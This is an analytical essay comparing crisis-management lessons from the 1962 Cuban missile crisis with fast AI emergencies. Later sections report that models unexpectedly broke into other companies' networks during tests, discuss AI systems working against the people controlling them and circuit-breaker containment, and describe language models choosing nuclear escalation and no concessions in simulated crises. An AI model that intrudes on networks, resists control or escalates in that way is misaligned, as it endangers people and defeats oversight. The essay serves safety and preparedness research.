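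Wendt and Dessler explain how a choice can become a constraint, but they offer no way to measure its strength. Their arguments would be equally true of a president who carried out the plan and of one who ignored it. To judge how much leaders matter, we need to look at what they can do to a routine.

### Three ways leaders affect routines

Leaders can change a routine before anything sets it off. Kennedy did this with the Jupiters on 22 October, before his television address. He feared that the Soviets might answer an American attack on Cuba by hitting a Jupiter site, and that the crews would assume a general war had begun and fire. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, says on the White House recording that the Joint Chiefs saw no need for a new order because the standing instructions already covered this. Kennedy insisted, and the Chiefs told American commanders in Europe that nobody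 was to fire the Jupiters without the president's specific authority, even after an attack. If anyone tried, the Americans guarding the warheads were to destroy or disable them.

A single prohibition of this kind is easy to teach and to check. But nobody attacked Turkey, so we do not know whether the crews would have obeyed it, and the Chiefs may have been right that the order added nothing. Moscow explicitly prohibited Pliyev, its commander in Cuba, from using nuclear weapons, and no one in his command used any. By Garbuz's account, Moscow never answered Pliyev's question about spy planes, and his subordinates shot one down. The comparison between these two cases is imperfect, because without an invasion the officers had much less reason to use a nuclear weapon than to fire at Anderson's plane.

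Leaders can also veto a routine, as Kennedy did when he held back the reprisal. A veto works only if the leader hears in time and the people carrying out the routine stop to ask. The plan of 23 October reserved the decision for Kennedy, but Khrushchev had no chance to step in because Grechko did not wait for Moscow. Dobbs calculates that the Strategic Air Command took an hour and a half to tell McNamara that Maultsby's U-2 had entered Soviet airspace. Kennedy and McNamara learned only afterwards that nuclear-armed American fighters had taken off in response. Allison believed that leaders cannot substantially change an organization's rehearsed actions in a particular situation. Kennedy's veto is compatible with that view, because cancelling an air strike is much easier than redesigning one.

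Finally, leaders can limit how long a dangerous routine runs. On 27 October McNamara thought the United States could keep flying over Cuba and losing aircraft for perhaps two to four more days. If each day of flights had carried a 20 per cent chance of another loss, the chance of at least one over four days would have been 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. Waiting several days for Khrushchev's reply could therefore have increased the danger. The Chiefs reduced it by agreeing to send no U-2s on 28 October, and later that night it was decided to photograph Cuba from an aircraft that would stay out of missile range. Khrushchev's announcement the next morning then removed the immediate reason for a strike. But another dangerous routine, the American bomber alert, continued to grow for another week.

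## What the principles of crisis management are and how well 1962 supports them

Kennedy's delay after the loss of Anderson's U-2 is an example of what strategists came to call crisis management, which means protecting a state's essential interests in a confrontation while avoiding war. The Stanford political scientist Alexander George tried to set out principles for it. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971) lists seven requirements that George drew from published accounts of how Kennedy and his advisers compared their military options. George returned to the subject in *Avoiding War* (1991), and other scholars have added to his list.

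### How each principle is meant to work

George distinguished a country's military capabilities from its usable options, and the seven requirements describe what makes an option usable. In 1962 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and enough aircraft to wreck the missile sites in Cuba, but few ways of using them that Kennedy was willing to order.

The president must authorize each military step himself and follow events closely enough to change the plan. He should also build pauses into military operations to give the opponent time to work out what has happened, consider any proposals and decide whether to stop. Contradictory statements or actions during a pause would waste it.

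The opponent also has to draw the right conclusions. Each military move should show resolve and match the president's stated demand. The opponent may see no point in conceding if he suspects that the president wants more than that, and he may hold out if he suspects that the president would settle for much less. Threats should come with diplomatic proposals so that the opponent knows how to end the confrontation. If a move looks like the start of a large war, he may conclude that diplomacy is over.

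Any force the president uses should hit its target and little else, because a botched attack looks weak and a misdirected one sends the wrong message. It also should not hurt the opponent so badly that he has to retaliate immediately. George doubted that any use of force could avoid this danger entirely, so he thought the president must also be able to deter the worst kinds of escalation.

Later lists give more attention to limiting aims and leaving the opponent a way out. Swaine's *Understanding the Historical Record*, which introduces a study of crises between the United States and China, sets out eight principles adapted from the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. Leaders should pursue limited aims, which lower the stakes and slow escalation, and their military moves should signal a wish to negotiate. They should also let the opponent back down without humiliation, because an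 opponent who cannot retreat may become desperate enough to strike first. George's 1971 list does not separately require leaders to provide a way out. When he wrote it, Kennedy's former aides were still denying the Jupiter deal, the best example from 1962 of providing one.

Pauses may also help the side that creates them. *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) summarizes research in which moderate stress improves people's performance and severe stress damages it. Some leaders react badly to a shock but recover if they have time. When China entered the Korean War, Harry Truman first blamed his Republican opponents and then dealt with the problem. Kennedy's six days of secrecy also gave his advisers time, and several of them moved away from an immediate air strike.

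### Where the principles conflict with military needs

George accepted that his requirements would strain "the experience, imagination, and patience of military professionals". He thought attempts to use force as a precise instrument eventually fail if civilians push them too far. Small, controllable steps also run out in a long crisis, so a president has to ration them.

Pauses created the most obvious conflict in 1962, because every day that Kennedy gave Khrushchev to think also gave Soviet crews a day to prepare their missiles. Kennedy's wish to avoid attacking a submarine conflicted with McNamara's fear of losing an American ship. Kennedy also wanted any air strike to be small, which conflicted with the Air Force's concern for its pilots. Officers who resisted the principles may still have understood them.

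Alerts create a similar problem. George warned that each side may feel obliged to prepare its forces in case crisis management fails, and that these preparations could make it fail. Swaine adds that the principles may be wrong for a government that wants the other side to give way without getting anything in return. They can also preserve peace by sacrificing essential interests, or invite further pressure by making a government look weak.

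### How the two governments did

The table covers the period from the discovery of the missiles to the settlement. It scores each government on George's requirements and the later additions, and cites one or two acts as evidence for each score. It combines the two requirements about the damage that force does.

| Principle | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Limited aims | Good: Kennedy demanded the removal of the missiles, not of Castro | Mixed: Khrushchev demanded the Jupiters' removal on 27 October and gave up the public demand a day later |
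| Political control of military moves | Mixed: the White House chose which ships to stop, but General Power broadcast the bomber alert uncoded on his own initiative | Mixed: Moscow forbade the use of nuclear weapons, but Grechko shot down a U-2 without approval |
| Pauses | Good: Kennedy postponed the reprisal for the U-2 | Good: the Presidium recalled most of the ships on 23 October |
| Clear signals | Mixed: the two sides still disagreed in November about whether the bargain covered the IL-28 bombers | Poor: Khrushchev sent letters with different terms on 26 and 27 October |
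| Force coordinated with diplomacy | Good: Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin a warning and an offer in the same meeting | Poor: the battery fired while Malinovsky thought an agreement was emerging |
| Precise force that does not provoke | Mixed: the blockade left the missile crews alone, but depth charges alarmed the crew of B-59 | Poor: Anderson's death brought the American reprisal plan into play |
| No appearance of a large war | Poor: the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 | Poor: crews had all 24 R-12 launchers ready by 27 October |
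| Signs of a wish to negotiate | Good: Kennedy accepted the main terms of Khrushchev's first letter | Good: Khrushchev offered a settlement on 26 October |
| An acceptable way out | Good: Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove the Jupiters | Good: Khrushchev accepted an oral promise about the Jupiters, which let Kennedy deny a trade |

The American government did better, with five good scores to the Soviet government's three. However, much of the weaker Soviet record comes from the shooting down of one aircraft, which counts against it under control, coordination and provocation. The Soviet record would look much worse if the scoring began in May, because it would then include Khrushchev's secret deployment. Swaine, drawing on George, considers a fait accompli one of the riskier strategies, since it depends on the opponent not resisting and leaves little chance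 to control events if he does.

Both governments did well on three of the principles: pausing, showing a wish to negotiate and offering an acceptable way out. Almost any crisis that ends in a bargain will include offers and concessions, so finding them in 1962 is weak evidence that they prevented a war. The case for pauses is stronger, because Kennedy could have attacked the battery at dawn on 28 October, before Khrushchev's announcement reached him.

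Using 1962 to support George's principles is also partly circular, because he derived them from the crisis and they were bound to fit American conduct fairly well. The breaches are more informative. Both governments broke several principles and still avoided war, so following all of them cannot be necessary to avoid it. The breaches may have made war more likely, but we cannot tell from a single peaceful outcome by how much.

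### Whether careful decisions lead to better outcomes

Other research examines how leaders reach decisions rather than how they use force. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) studied presidential decisions in 19 postwar crises from 1945 to 1975 and counted how many of seven symptoms of defective decision making each showed. They found that defective procedures tended to go with worse results for American interests and more international conflict.

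A simpler explanation for the result might be that an easy crisis gives a president time to consult widely and is also more likely to end well. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, offer some evidence against this explanation. They examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. Features of the situation mattered very little, but the structure of the decision-making group and its handling of information were both related to the outcomes. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), which returned to the original 19 crises, linked poor handling of information to earlier conditions such as closed-mindedness and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership.

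Researchers in this field still depend heavily on histories written by people who knew how each decision turned out. A historian writing about a disaster looks for ignored warnings, and may not look as hard after a success. Having separate experts rate the outcomes does not remove this bias from the accounts of how the decisions were made.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, argued that Herek and colleagues had used sources on the missile crisis that looked incomplete in light of new evidence. He questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for a good decision process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) defended their work in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Welch chose the missile crisis because it was the best documented of the study's 19 cases, so errors there raise doubts about the other 18, even though one wrongly coded case might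 not change the overall result.

The small, hurried meeting that agreed to offer the Jupiters' removal shows why the criteria are hard to settle. It was a poor procedure by ordinary standards of consultation, but a wider discussion might have leaked and made the offer impossible. Even if careful procedures produce better decisions, that would support George's principles only indirectly, since a group could weigh its options thoroughly and still choose to attack.

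### The case against believing in crisis management

The political scientist James Nathan (1975), in *The Missile Crisis*, called the events of 1962 a misleading model of foreign policy and identified seven beliefs that people thought they had confirmed. These included the beliefs that leaders can manage and even win crises, that domestic politics matters little, and that civilians can and must run the whole operation. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (Nathan, 1992) quotes McNamara's claim after the crisis that strategy no longer existed, "only crisis management".

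Later evidence supports much of Nathan's criticism. Kennedy's public warnings before the November elections helped make inaction politically impossible for him, the supposed victory included a secret concession, and officers on both sides acted without their leaders' knowledge. But another of the seven beliefs, that the Soviets seldom negotiated except under duress, fits the Presidium notes on Khrushchev's changing demands rather well.

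George shared some of Nathan's concern. He wrote that some officials had taken the crisis as proof that success was mostly a matter of nerve. He accepted that this misreading may have contributed to Lyndon Johnson's 1965 decision to bomb North Vietnam in the hope of coercing its government. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) cites the military historian Eliot Cohen's complaint that the missile crisis was not typical of post-war crises and offered statesmen little guidance.

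Lebow (1988), in *Nuclear Crisis Management*, went further and called crisis management "a dangerous illusion". He argued that the First World War began through pre-emption, loss of control and miscalculated escalation, and that all three could also start a nuclear war. Stress had made leaders erratic or even paralysed them in past crises, and he expected a nuclear crisis to be worse. According to a Publishers Weekly review, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein concluded in a later book, *We All Lost the Cold War*, that American threats provoked more than they restrained in 1962.

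If Lebow is right, confidence in crisis management is dangerous, because leaders who trust their skill may enter confrontations they would otherwise avoid. Suppose good management halves the chance of a crisis ending in war, from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, but confident leaders get into three crises instead of one. The total risk of war would rise from 4 per cent to about 5.9 per cent (1 − 0.98³). Whether this happens in practice depends on how far confidence changes leaders' behaviour, which is very hard to measure.

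Defenders of the principles can cite George's observation in 1986 that confrontations over Berlin, Korea, the Middle East, Cuba and the Indian Ocean had all ended without a shooting war between American and Soviet forces. He also thought such crises had become less frequent since the early Cold War, which Lebow's argument would not lead us to expect. But George gave most of the credit to fear of nuclear war, and only some to the rules of prudence the two governments had learned. The record therefore supports the nuclear revolution thesis at least as well as it supports his principles.

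Richard Goodwin, a former adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, warned in 1968 that strategic theory could persuade leaders they had a control over events "which we do not have". George thought most of Goodwin's concerns were reasonable but that he expected the wrong thing from theory. In George's view, theory cannot tell a president what to do in each crisis, but it can help him see how a new crisis differs from the last. George added in 1986 that leaders who know the principles may still fail to apply them.

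### Evidence from other crises

George's best example outside 1962 is a failure. In early November 1950, Truman's National Security Council recognized that Chinese troops had entered Korea and that the United States could not unify the country by force without a larger war, so it recommended negotiations. After sharp fighting, the Chinese had broken off contact, perhaps to see whether Washington would change its policy. But Washington let General Douglas MacArthur resume his advance towards the Chinese border, and on 25 November the Chinese launched an all-out offensive.

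George thought the Truman administration failed to create a pause, coordinate force with diplomacy, send consistent signals or avoid pushing China to escalate. The case is useful because a much larger war followed these failures. However, George admitted that nobody knew why the Chinese had withdrawn. They may have been following their usual guerrilla tactics, in which case a halt by MacArthur might only have delayed their offensive.

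Vietnam is a reason not to expect too much of these principles. George thought Johnson recognized their importance in 1965, yet the bombing failed to coerce North Vietnam and the war grew. After comparing Laos, Cuba and Vietnam, George and colleagues concluded that threats and limited force succeed only under special conditions. George later argued that avoiding war depends on leaders' incentives and opportunities as well as their skill. Structure could therefore still matter considerably, since a skilled leader may fail if his opponent prefers to fight.

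A larger sample would help to separate these influences. HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, counts more than 450 international crises since the end of the First World War, 45 per cent of which involved no violence. Peaceful endings are common, so a single one is weak evidence of how well the leaders performed. To test the principles, researchers could ask people who do not know the outcomes to score each government's conduct, then check whether higher scores went with less violence in crises over similar stakes.

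The principles have spread to China. *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* (Johnston, 2016) traces how Chinese specialists adopted a very similar list from American research, although some in the Chinese military at first found it too "Western". The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* recommends much the same rules, citing historical cases and years of simulations with Chinese participants. This shows that specialists in two rival countries find the advice sensible, but it doesn't show that the advice works under pressure.

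Johnston also cites two Chinese specialists who argue that the usual principles no longer apply once a crisis threatens a country's core interests, and that the government should then respond resolutely, by force if necessary, though with some restraint. If both sides reasoned this way, they would abandon the principles in the crises most likely to end in war. Kennedy and Khrushchev both believed vital interests were at stake in October 1962, but each kept looking for terms the other could accept.

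## Whether those principles work in fast AI emergencies

George's principles assume that leaders have some time to think and that their opponent can understand a signal and accept a bargain. Both assumptions may be false in an AI emergency, in which an AI system quickly causes or threatens severe harm.

### Three kinds of emergency

An AI system can give soldiers false information during a confrontation between states. The people responsible for a system can lose control of it, meaning they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Someone can also use a working system to do severe harm, for example in a campaign of cyberattacks. The times in the table are rough judgements.

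| | AI error in a military confrontation | Loss of control | Severe misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A rival government, which may not know about the error | The AI system itself, or nobody | Criminals or a government, often unidentified at first |
| Who has authority | Political leaders and military commanders | The developer at first; government powers may be unclear | AI companies, network operators, police and cyber agencies |
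| Time available | Hours or days | Minutes to years | Hours to weeks |
| Is a pause possible? | Yes, if commanders can call off their own operation | Only if people can still cut the system off | Partly, because attackers may switch to another tool |

The range for loss of control is wide because the term covers very different events. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to control it, from accidental ones, which have no opponent. In some accidental cases, many systems interact too quickly for anyone to intervene. In others, a society comes to depend on AI over several years until it can no longer switch the AI off.

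The people affected may not know at first which kind of emergency they face. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article for The Intercept. A victim of such a break-in could easily have blamed a foreign government.

### The Chinese ship

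The clearest reported example of an AI error in a confrontation comes from the American war with Iran in spring 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report produced using AI wrongly identified its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

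Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes an account from CNN's sources. A special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence from a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write the result up as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake.

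CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report had "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. Accounts differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst, while The Straits Times mentions only officials. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

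In this incident, as in 1962, American forces prepared to stop a rival power's ship over a suspected nuclear cargo. But the missiles in Cuba were real, and Kennedy had photographs of them. He also had the Navy board a ship from outside the Soviet bloc first, whereas the 2026 operation targeted a Chinese vessel. None of these accounts mentions any exchange between Washington and Beijing, or whether the president knew about the plan.

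The false radar report from Moorestown is a closer match, since it also came from a mistake in handling information. The operators there could wait to see whether Tampa exploded. In the 2026 case, officials caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship. If they had missed it, their next chance to discover it would probably have been the boarding, which was the dangerous act.

Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required a violent boarding, Chinese retaliation and escalation to nuclear war, and nobody has good evidence about how likely each step was. He is more persuasive when he stresses that the chatbot was working under direct human supervision. This supervision did not prevent the error from spreading, and putting the chatbot's conclusion into a standard format probably made it look more reliable.

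### How far six days would go

Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing them. He could use that time because Khrushchev did not know the Americans had found the missiles, and because Soviet crews needed time to finish the sites.

Current reporting deadlines would take up much of a similar period. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

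Suppose an AI company discovers a cyber campaign that has already affected ten organizations, and the number affected doubles every 12 hours. The table shows how many organizations would be affected by each deadline if nobody acted before then.

| Time after discovery | Comparison | Organizations affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | Discovery | 10 |
| 24 hours | California's deadline | 40 |
| 48 hours | EU deadline for critical infrastructure | 160 |
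| 72 hours | New York's deadline | 640 |
| 144 hours | Kennedy's six days | 40,960 |

The numbers are invented, and real growth would slow as attackers ran out of easy targets. A company can also suspend the attackers' accounts before it reports anything. But the example shows why waiting could do more harm than it did in 1962. Each extra day then gave the Soviets time to prepare a few more launchers, and they had only 24. If harm keeps doubling, most of it happens in the last day or two.

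Secrecy would also be less useful than it was to Kennedy. A government responding to a cyber campaign has to warn possible victims quickly, and the warning will probably reach the attackers too.

### The principles one by one

The next table applies the principles used earlier to score the 1962 crisis. For loss of control, the AI system counts as the opponent.

| Principle | AI error in a confrontation | Loss of control | Severe misuse |
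|---|---|---|---|
| Limited aims | Holds | Needs changing | Holds |
| Political control of each move | Holds, but must cover information too | Needs changing | Needs changing |
| Pauses | Holds | Needs changing | Needs changing |
| Clear signals | Holds | Fails | Needs changing |
| Force coordinated with diplomacy | Holds | Needs changing | Holds if a state is responsible |
| Precise force that does not provoke | Holds | Needs changing | Holds |
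| No appearance of a large war | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Signs of a wish to negotiate | Holds | Fails | Holds if a state is responsible |
| An acceptable way out | Holds | Needs changing | Holds if a state is responsible |

**Limited aims.** A government can limit what it demands from a rival or from the state behind a cyber campaign. When an AI system is out of control, Gruetzemacher thinks it is enough at first to stop it from operating freely, but he argues that people should keep the restrictions in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A developer could not safely leave an uncontrolled system half contained, so the final aim cannot be as limited as Kennedy's was when he left Castro in power.

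**Political control.** Commanders were able to call off the boarding of the Chinese ship, but they had nearly ordered it because of a false report. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in their information, even if only people can order a launch. Leaders need to know which claims came from an AI system and whether anyone has checked them against the original evidence. In the other two emergencies, a leader may have no time to approve each step, so they would have to approve limits in advance.

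A pause gives a rival government time to think, as it gave Khrushchev. An uncontrolled AI system will keep acting when its developer pauses, so people have to stop it by isolating it or cutting off its computing power. During a cyber campaign, companies should act at once, but governments should usually wait to retaliate until they know who is responsible.

Signals and negotiation are no use with a malfunctioning system that has no demands of its operators. Gruetzemacher suggests that strong defences might deter an adversarial system that estimates its chances of success, but this is speculation. He borrows the idea of an escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, mainly to match each response to the danger and decide who must authorize it. Signals still matter between governments, but an accusation over a cyber campaign will not change much if it names the wrong country.

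In a loss of control, combining force with diplomacy would mean warning other governments before a shutdown affects them. If one country cut its network links without explanation, its neighbours might think they were under attack.

**Precision.** An imprecise response could do more damage than the incident itself, even though a malfunctioning system can't be provoked. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most one facility. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down part of a network or a group of data centres. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, and could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

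**The appearance of war.** Gruetzemacher briefly notes that nuclear weapons could conceivably create the conditions of a Class 2 shutdown. A nuclear explosion over one country would terrify its rivals whatever its purpose, and even an ordinary blackout could look like preparation for an attack. This principle may therefore matter more in a loss of control than it did in 1962.

**A way out.** An AI error gives governments an unusually easy way to back down, because they can blame the machine. Each would want evidence, however, since a government could use the same excuse for a deliberate act. In a loss of control, the developer's staff need a way out, because they might hide an incident if reporting it would ruin the company. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU code addresses this by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

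### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Leaders short of time may ask an AI system what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, would act as leaders of fictional nuclear-armed states in a crisis. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and disclosed this only to that model.

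At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. With a deadline, its win rate also rose from zero to 75 per cent. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser escalation that a simulated accident turned into all-out war.

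The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times the length of the ExComm's recorded discussions, but made no concessions, whereas Kennedy offered to remove the Jupiters. More deliberation therefore does not guarantee restraint, at least in these models.

The study's design limits how directly the results apply to a real crisis. Every game produced a winner, so the models had little reason to look for a settlement that suited both sides. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not return, and the instructions gave one state a risk-tolerant leader. Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. The study also included only 21 games, and companies have since released newer models.

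Other studies suggest that models' choices depend heavily on wording and format. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models single multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and most of these were threats. When asked the same escalation question five times, models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English. Jensen and colleagues report that the same paper found some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese.

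The lower rates of nuclear use do not contradict Payne, because a model has many more chances to escalate in a long contest than in answering a single question. But the inconsistency is itself a serious problem, since a president who got different answers five minutes apart would have no good way to choose between them.

### Whether speed defeats deliberation

The argument that AI will leave no time for crisis management is partly about wars between smaller states. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that none of the Cold War's proxy conflicts turned into a great-power war. They attribute this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded. It relied on direct communication, hours to decide, and enough distance between the great powers and their allies for the great powers to hold back. They think AI could shorten the time for decisions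 and weaken these restraints, although AI tools for crisis management could offset some of the damage.

In the incident with the Chinese ship, however, people decided to use the chatbot, circulate its conclusion and prepare the boarding, and people called it off. The technology did not require them to move so quickly. According to Geo News, CNN's sources warned that pressure to produce intelligence faster could make analysts more likely to accept an AI system's conclusions without enough checking. The Jerusalem Post adds that officials justify the rapid adoption of AI by the need to keep up with China. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this kind of structural pressure, but a commander could still have insisted on another hour of checking.

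Verifying intelligence takes skilled people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified one target as a school. It quotes Shanahan, a former official, who said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that military targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

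AI could help those people by comparing a claim with the original documents or searching for evidence against it. It could also do a first pass over reconnaissance photographs much faster than the interpreters of 1962 could. A second check helps most if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Two independent checks that each catch 80 per cent of errors would together miss 4 per cent. If both missed the same errors, they would together miss 20 per cent, and the second check would make people more confident without catching anything new.

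The need for speed is therefore a strong argument against deliberation while harm is spreading automatically, as in some cyberattacks and accidental losses of control. It is a weaker argument in a military confrontation, where much of the hurry comes from the governments' own plans. Once people have contained an incident, they may have days to decide whom to blame and whether to retaliate.

### What governments and researchers have prepared

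In its July 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), the research organization RAND found large gaps in planning for a loss of control over AI. It found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that early warning depended mainly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little independent checking. The report recommended a shared definition of loss of control, clear rules for passing warnings upwards, regular exercises and containment measures that people could use quickly.

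In an exercise in Washington that April, participants played American agencies and foreign governments responding to ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. One participant concluded in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies. He also doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one.

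China has an established emergency system to build on. According to Zhang and colleagues, its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September for generative AI services set out four severity levels and four phases of work: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues still consider preparation for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, since most existing rules concern harmful content and ordinary security problems.

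A plan also needs a reliable way to decide when to use it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention and tried them on ten cases. Under the criteria, five cases called for full escalation, two for an alert and three for no international response. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign.

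Gomez and colleagues criticize laws that wait for confirmed harm. California law, for example, counts the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the best time to act may have passed. They prefer the World Health Organization's approach to smallpox, where a single case requires notification.

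Their criteria also have a gap, because they follow existing laws in excluding military incidents. One of the three discarded cases involved military targeting. The criteria would probably have excluded the Chinese ship incident too, even though it was a near miss between two nuclear powers.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) rated the capabilities governments would need against a range of scenarios, rather than trying to predict the most likely one. Existing institutions seemed able to handle parts of a cyber or biological emergency. Loss of control looked much harder to handle, with some scenarios requiring 12 of the 13 capabilities.

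If each of those 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all 12 would work about 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²). The pilot is too small to support firm conclusions, since it covered 13 of 65 capabilities and at most two people rated each one. But it suggests that a government with one excellent emergency measure could still fail.

### Acting on authority given in advance

Rehearsed routines are the obvious remedy for a lack of time. Allison's point about repertoires applies here, because leaders in a hurry can use only what their organizations have already practised. Pre-delegation saves more time because subordinates can act without asking first. In an AI emergency, an engineer, a network operator or an automatic switch could fill that role.

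Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control. He bases them on safeguards such as the rules that halt stock trading during a crash and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when it exceeds safe limits. The breakers should be easy to reset, and if one fails, it should leave the AI system disconnected. For adversarial cases, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, with more senior officials authorizing the more drastic ones. His scheme does not cover detection or verification, so it does not explain how an official would tell an accident from an adversarial case in the first few minutes.

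The danger is that a routine will run when it should not. After the false alarm at Volk Field in 1962, an officer had just enough time to stop the interceptors. An automatic breaker may act too fast for anyone to stop it.

Suppose a monitor checks a data centre every hour and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 58 per cent. If a real emergency happened once in twenty years and the monitor always caught it, only about 5 per cent of alarms would be real. An automatic response would be worthwhile only if it did less than about 5 per cent of the harm it could prevent. Pausing one data centre for an hour might easily pass this test, but shutting down a national power grid almost certainly would not.

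Gruetzemacher similarly thinks that automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures because a false alarm would be so destructive, and that these measures need the highest political authority and very reliable verification. But he also suggests that operators may need instructions to proceed by default if they cannot reach the people in charge. Moscow faced the same problem with Pliyev. A commander who is cut off may be helpless unless he has been given authority in advance, but giving him that authority means he may start a disaster because a telephone line is down.

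Leaders could sensibly delegate actions that stop something and are easy to undo, while keeping control of attacks and of shutdowns that could kill people. Kennedy's order to disable the Jupiter missiles if anyone tried to fire them without his authority worked this way. The rule is harder to apply when an AI system runs a hospital or a missile defence, because switching it off could kill people. Developers and governments would have to identify such systems beforehand and practise running the hospitals and defences without AI.

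Even a harmless stop can alarm people who do not know the reason for it. Gruetzemacher proposes that governments agree in advance how they would disconnect infrastructure across borders. They would still need a way to tell each other that a sudden disconnection was a safety measure. The US and China could do this through a direct channel for AI incidents.

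## Direct lines between rivals, from the 1963 hotline to the 2026 AI incident channel

Washington and Moscow had no direct channel in October 1962. When Dobrynin sent a telegram home, a messenger collected it from the Soviet embassy and took it to Western Union. Dobrynin recalled hoping that the messenger would "not stop to chat on the way with some girl" (quoted in Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

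### Letters that took half a day

Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow before ten in the morning, Washington time. The embassy had to translate it and cable it in sections, and the last section reached the State Department after nine that evening. The next day Khrushchev broadcast his second message over Radio Moscow, and Kennedy heard of it within minutes from a news agency report.

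Khrushchev had sent the two messages about a day apart, but Washington finished receiving the first only about thirteen hours before it heard the second. His change of terms therefore looked more abrupt than it was, and some of Kennedy's advisers wondered whether colleagues in Moscow had overruled him.

Radio was fast but public. Once Khrushchev had demanded on the air that the United States remove the Jupiters, Turkey and the other NATO allies knew about it, and Kennedy could not openly accept without seeming to trade away an ally's defences. Khrushchev still chose radio for his announcement on 28 October, when he believed an American attack might be close.

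A faster private line would have helped with these exchanges, but not with every danger. Kennedy could have used one to explain Maultsby's flight over Siberia, but only after the Strategic Air Command had told him about it. A line between the two capitals also could not have reached the crew of B-59.

### The teleprinter link of 1963

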